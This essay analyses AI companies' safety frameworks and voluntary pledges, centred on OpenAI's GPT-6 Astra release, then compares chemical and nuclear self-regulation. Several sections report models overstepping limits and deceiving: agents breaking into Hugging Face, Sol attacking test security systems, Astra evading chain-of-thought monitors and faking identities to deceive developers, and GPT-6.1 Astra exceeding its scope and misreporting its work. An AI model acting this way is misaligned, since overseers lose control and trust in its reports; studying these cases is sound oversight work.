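| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI did pause work, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This is much stricter than its response in June, when staff saw no need to stop the suspicious activity.

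OpenAI's framework only partly explains its precautions. The company links the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face attack, and the larger runs it held back for longer were for future versions of Astra. Its concern that Astra might be Critical led it to delay parts of the model's development and release, pause Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and monitor all of the model's tool use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new versions also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use them. These measures are substantial, but it is hard to know how many of them OpenAI would have taken without the attack.

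### Did OpenAI "halt further development"?

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. The framework requires a halt once a model has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had. The requirement also ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company published a list of new controls that same day. It had put many of them in place by the time it confirmed the rating.

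OpenAI can reasonably say that it followed its rule as written. But readers of the framework in 2025 could have expected a Critical model to halt development for some time, and OpenAI released its first one 27 days after raising the possibility. OpenAI both writes the standard for Critical safeguards and judges whether it has met that standard, so it decides how long a required halt lasts.

In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still saying it would do so, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition, and so released its most dangerous model to date under rules it had already called too narrow.

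### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

In OpenAI's tests, Astra clearly improved on the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, much as its agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. At launch, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

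A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to block harmful requests and monitoring to stop the model from taking unauthorized actions.

OpenAI discloses a weakness in the monitoring in *Safety overview* (2026). Much of it relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra can control this text better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI points out that the tests were artificial and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol, but says it takes the trend seriously.

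Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Even so, the result fits poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model.

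### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations and commits the company to an appropriate investigation. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that staff warnings about security had gone unheeded at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face attack.

It is also unclear who now does the work the framework requires. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

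The framework's scope was part of the problem. It requires misalignment safeguards for a High model when the company uses the model widely in-house, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. OpenAI has since admitted that before the attack it did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

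### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported what it had done.

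The decision probably hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's developer conference and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thought it unlikely that OpenAI made the announcement to stir up interest, since investors had been reacting badly to safety worries, but expected people to dismiss it on those grounds. The announcement did help OpenAI's reputation somewhat, since the company signed the White House accord the next day. But a company that cared only about its reputation could have released the model and said nothing about the test results.

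It is less clear that the Preparedness Framework was the reason. The framework lists several ways to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, including showing that it rarely deceives or schemes, or that monitoring would catch it if it did. OpenAI might have been able to defend a release on the second ground but chose not to. The decision is good evidence that people inside the company can stop a product, but weaker evidence that its published rules require them to.

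OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults that kept this one from release. Unlike xAI's limit on lying, the bar that Jain mentioned is not a published threshold, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later model has met it or OpenAI has lowered it.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modeled on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

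Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. Even if OpenAI keeps making good decisions, Google, xAI and Meta have strong incentives to release any model that would help them catch up. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

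## Pledges made to governments, and the studies that scored them

So far, governments have mostly asked developers for promises, while Jackson wants governments to decide which models are safe enough to release. American developers made promises to the White House in 2023, then to a group of governments at a summit in Seoul, and to the White House again in September 2026. Many companies signed the same text, so researchers can compare how well each one kept it, which is much harder with rules each company writes for itself.

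### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The companies promised to:

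1. test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
2. share information on managing risks with each other, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. help outsiders find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made something;
6. report publicly what their systems can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use them for;
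7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

At Seoul in May 2024, the major developers promised to keep and follow safety frameworks that link levels of danger to particular safeguards. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote other terms in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The companies would "provide public transparency" about how they carried out the promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit." They would share the more sensitive details with their home governments instead. They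 would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models' risks, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that none did.

### A testing framework the public can't read

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a partnership with companies that the government should not "stifle". On 4 August officials showed the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework.

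Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Under the terms reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a developer can choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

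Under one reported term, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. This would be a real constraint because companies often use a new model in-house before they sell it. The Hugging Face attack partly involved an unreleased model.

People who agree on little else have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, told Nolan's readers, in effect, that rules only the companies have seen can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, objected to burying oversight inside the national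 security apparatus.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their makers a review, but smaller developers worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most.

On 9 September ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They pointed out that a government that sees a model first could also keep it from the public, and that Congress needed to read the framework while writing its own rules.

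Their distinction is sensible. If officials published the exact tests, developers could train models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly. Currently, a developer can tell customers that the government reviewed its model, and those customers have no way of knowing what the review involved.

### The accord of September 2026

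On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI was new. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the "four layers" of oversight that developers of frontier models should have:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the model from hacking other systems.
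- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

This is more specific than the 2023 text about who should check whom, and it responds to failures that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models reached outside systems during testing. But Mascellino describes no equivalent of the 2023 promise to report publicly, and the outside auditor's findings go to the company's board. The accord fits on one page, which leaves little room to say who counts as independent or how often and how thoroughly companies should be audited.

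The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that this list omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies that deceive their customers and so would be the obvious agency to act if a signatory broke its public pledge.

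The signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to make them "laws or regulations". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

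### How Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments

The accord is too recent for anyone to have measured whether companies are keeping it, but researchers have examined the 2023 commitments thoroughly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments were too loosely written to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four items: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

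They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got 1 for an item if they found documents showing that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they found nothing or not enough. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. A company's total score is the percentage of the 30 items for which it got a point.

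Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and item. They disagreed on 117, nearly a quarter, and the whole team then discussed and settled those. Two people marking by coin toss would disagree on about half. Wang and colleagues blame the vague wording for much of the disagreement.

The companies scored 52% on average in the final version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 items out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The highest score among the other ten companies was IBM's 53%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

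| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports what people shouldn't use its models for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It tests for every kind of risk listed in the commitment | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
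| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage such reporting. The companies did much worse on items that would cost money or give outsiders access.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three items, worth one point each: describing cybersecurity for the weights, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting staff access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points, and Google and Amazon got one each. The other 11, including Meta and Nvidia, got none.

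The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, some of the high scores are for things the companies would have done without signing.

### Why disclosure isn't the same as practice

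A company that scored zero for weight security may still protect its weights. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing their defences publicly could help attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because at least one company satisfied each of the three security items publicly, the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

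Some companies also gained or lost points because a commitment hardly applied to them. Several signatories develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. On watermarking, by contrast, the eight companies with no audio or image models got full marks by default, which helped raise the average to 92%. The eight that make such models averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment.

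Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies got a point for having a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government consortium, although it wasn't clear that members shared any information about risks there.

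OpenAI's record shows that a high score can reveal little about safety. The company came first on evidence from 2023 and 2024, but in July 2026 it lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Readers could hardly have predicted this from the study, because none of its 30 items covers whether a company can contain a model while testing it, and nobody had thought to ask for such a promise in 2023.

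The study measures only how much evidence the companies had offered that they were keeping their word. Well over a year after most of them signed, they had offered evidence for about half of their promises on average. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public report, perhaps after six months. The September accord follows the second recommendation fairly well, since five of its six signatories are leading model developers, but it doesn't follow the other two.

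### Google's missing model card

The clearest dispute over a pledge to the White House began three months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. Google had committed in 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best models of the time. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave.

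On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published a model card. The spokesperson didn't say whether Google had let the British or American government institutes test the model, though the British institute had tested earlier versions of Gemini. Nolan and Kahn thought this omission might itself break the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part.

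Google responded to complaints about publication by talking about testing. It may well have run every test it should have, but nobody outside the company could tell. The terms that Nolan and Kahn quote don't give a date for the report, so Google could also have said that it hadn't promised to publish by a particular time. But the results are supposed to help people judge whether the model is fit for release, and people are already using it by the time a late report appears.

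OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 short and thin. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that if companies couldn't keep "their most basic safety and transparency commitments", they were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also blamed the pressure to be first. These lapses are stronger evidence that companies gave the reports low priority than that they acted in bad faith. A model card costs little compared with training a model, so a company that treated it as a condition of release would have had it ready. Google apparently treated it as paperwork it could finish after release.

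### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a broader scope than the 2023 commitments. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Axios reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose to fourth place. xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe) failed.

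The reviewers worked mainly from public policies, research, news reports and companies' disclosures, so their grades have much the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' scores. They also had answers to the institute's survey, but four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not complete it. Three of those four received failing grades. Companies that don't care about safety may be less likely to respond, but a company that doesn't respond also gives the reviewers less to credit.

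The index and the study use similar evidence, and both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places, but they measure different things. The study gave OpenAI 83% for doing what it had promised in 2023, while the index gave it a C for how well its practices deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A company can keep modest promises and still be unprepared for those dangers. The index's reviewers were harshest about existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple civilization. They credited companies for research on models' inner workings and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but thought these measures wouldn't keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

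The panel's finding most relevant to the critics' charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's change is plain from the text of its policy. OpenAI's case is more debatable, because its framework still requires a halt for a Critical model, despite the 2025 clause about rivals' releases.

An obvious objection to the index is that its publisher is a campaigner. The institute organized the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when announcing the results that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share the institute's fears. A reviewer who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet is unlikely to give an A to a company trying to build it. This is a good reason to discount the absolute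 grades, but it matters less for the ranking, since the reviewers' general pessimism applies to every company.

Mistral made a more specific complaint, telling Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. It also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that risk because anyone can examine them. Outside researchers can indeed study an open model without asking permission. But customers can also remove its safety controls, and the developer can't take the model back afterwards. Mistral also left the survey unanswered, which openness doesn't explain.

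Tegmark says the index is already affecting discussions inside companies. He cites the survey response as a sign that they care, since hardly any were interested at first. This is the publisher's own assessment, and answering a survey is a much smaller step for a company than delaying a model.

### When a pledge becomes law

Three states have turned parts of these pledges into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report incidents, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

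Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These developers will then have to pay for the audits whether or not they signed the White House accord.

These laws give officials an enforcement role that no one had under the 2023 commitments. When Google failed to produce a model card, journalists could only keep asking for it. Under SB 53, the state can investigate a company that violates its own framework and seek a penalty. A developer can rewrite its framework, but it can't avoid the duty to follow it just by announcing that circumstances have changed.

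The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Earlier this year, Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. Even if regulators were certain to catch a breach, the fine alone would not deter a company from skipping a test that would delay a product by a day. An investigation and the publicity around it might, as might older laws with larger penalties, such as those California is using to sue OpenAI.

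### Anthropic's two rulebooks

A law that makes companies follow their own safety rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are easier to follow. Anthropic supported SB 53 and suggested that it would require every company to explain how it assesses and reduces the risks from its models. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The framework defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

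Anthropic's late tests in 2024 show why a company might choose vaguer wording. If the policy it broke had been its legal framework under SB 53, the three-day delay could have been a violation, and disclosing it an admission. A company that had only promised to test "regularly" would have had nothing to admit. A competent lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording even to a client that intended to test on time.

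Audits won't solve this problem by themselves, because an auditor can report that a company's controls work as the company says they do even if those controls are inadequate. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. The audits in Illinois and in the White House accord could have the same limitation.

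Anthropic has a reasonable defence for keeping its detailed voluntary policy separate from the document that SB 53 covers, since this let it promise more than it was willing to be sued over. If every sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic might have cut it back, and the public would have lost the more ambitious document. But about two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. The state couldn't object, because the promise had never been in the document covered by the law.

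Gallagher predicts that the rest of the industry will copy the most safety-conscious company. OpenAI did publish its own separate document for legal purposes in May, though that doesn't prove the legal one is weak. Gallagher works for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, and the prediction rests mostly on a single company. The incentive is still real, and it comes from the design of the law rather than from anyone's bad character.

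### The argument for flexible law

Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to set its standards, sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as arguably a strength. Later events give this view some support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report from the House's task force on AI. The remark suited his party's leader, who opposes regulation, but the problem is real. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, the state would now be enforcing a sixfold safety margin that Anthropic later said nobody could calculate with confidence.

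Legislators could still set a minimum without writing technical details into a statute. For instance, they could require a framework to attach some safeguard to every level of risk it defines, and leave the choice of safeguard to people who understand the models. They could write this requirement without predicting the future of AI. As Gallagher describes it, the Frontier Compliance Framework would not meet the requirement.

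Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a more ambitious arrangement called regulatory markets, though no such system exists yet. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of some risk, and private bodies that it licensed and supervised would compete to develop methods of achieving them. These bodies could update their methods much faster than a legislature could amend a law. But they would also have an incentive to attract developers by being lenient, so the system's effectiveness would depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised them.

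In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed this recommendation, much of what California and New York now require of developers would become voluntary again.

The lead sponsors of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't think those laws are enough, and on 3 September 2026 they asked the frontier developers for one more pledge. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", an agreement to slow development until safety research has caught up, with third parties able to verify compliance. They said this wouldn't replace legislation, but that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

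An agreement of this kind would address Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its promise to pause, which was that it would be pausing alone. Less than four weeks later, five frontier developers and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They agreed to audits and regular meetings about standards, but not to any limit on how fast they would develop AI.

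## Voluntary codes in the chemical, nuclear and software industries

Nobody can yet say whether signing pledges made AI developers more careful, partly because nearly all the leading developers signed. Wang and colleagues could count what the signatories had published, but they had no similar group of non-signatories to compare them with. The chemical industry offers better evidence. Most American chemical companies stayed out of their industry's safety programme, and the law required both members and non-members to report their pollution, so economists could compare the two groups.

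### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry, because most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, introduced Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes told companies what to do without setting specific results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, and a scheme to save office paper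 might have counted as waste reduction.

Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

Some scholars thought a voluntary code could work because executives would shame laggards at meetings, spread new norms and share good methods. Others expected dirty companies to join for protection and make little effort. King and Lenox warned that such a programme could become a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. Todor Markov later used the same phrase about OpenAI's Charter.

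### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires emergency action, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

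The companies that joined were already dirtier than others of similar size in the same sectors. After 1990 their scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.80. It was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The second estimate depends entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

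They found a clearer difference in total emissions. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One explanation they suggest is that the programme helped by drawing campaigners' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so many members could truthfully have claimed large cuts since joining. The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this kind. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, for example, lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants. Such a figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect without a comparison with non-members.

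### Allowing for companies' choice to join

Members might have improved slowly because companies with hard-to-clean plants were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They used data on 3,278 plants and their 1,759 parent companies from 1988 to 2001.

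*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the paper, gives an example. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so Dow is more likely to join. Membership would also cover its Louisiana plant, where the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of membership from differences in pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow doesn't learn something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

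The published paper estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the average decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size. Most of its analyses showed no average effect, and a few showed a rise of 7–9%. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

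This estimate is some of the best evidence from any industry for the critics' claim that making a pledge can be worse than making none. It fits King and Lenox's suggestion that membership worked like insurance, relieving pressure on companies that then made less effort, but it doesn't prove that this was the reason.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that the programme did much better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66, or about 15% of the same baseline. The codes may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. An accident injures a company's own staff and wrecks its own equipment, while neighbours bear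 most of the harm from routine emissions, which likely explains why the programme did worse on pollution.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected companies' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. The evidence about accidents suggests that members had earned some of that protection, but their record on pollution didn't justify it.

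### Adding outside auditors

When reporters asked about the pollution findings in 2002, the trade body said it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to be certified by independent auditors, who visited headquarters and plants. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

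Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

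This may be because auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, which it could have without cutting its emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of the emissions paper, also report that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do many of the same things, which left less for certification to add. The spread of these rules also shows that Responsible Care didn't prevent regulation permanently, though it may have delayed some of it.

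### How nuclear operators inspected each other

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. Rees interviewed well over 100 people and found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the operators.

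After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its 2011 report describes INPO inspections far more demanding than anything in Responsible Care. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection couldn't come from the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and at least another week writing up their findings.

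INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out the grades at a private meeting of the chief executives of all 26 operators. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it there. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Responsible Care had also relied on peer pressure, but its members could judge each other only by their self-assessments.

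Poor grades also cost operators money, because their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged higher premiums for badly rated sites. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, adds that federal liability law in effect made the operators insure one another against a major accident.

INPO had the backing of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) noted in *NRC's Relationship With the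 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO had no legal power to do any of this alone.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved, according to figures from INPO's president, James Ellis, in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By Ellis's time the average had fallen to zero, and workers' routine radiation exposure had dropped by a factor of six.

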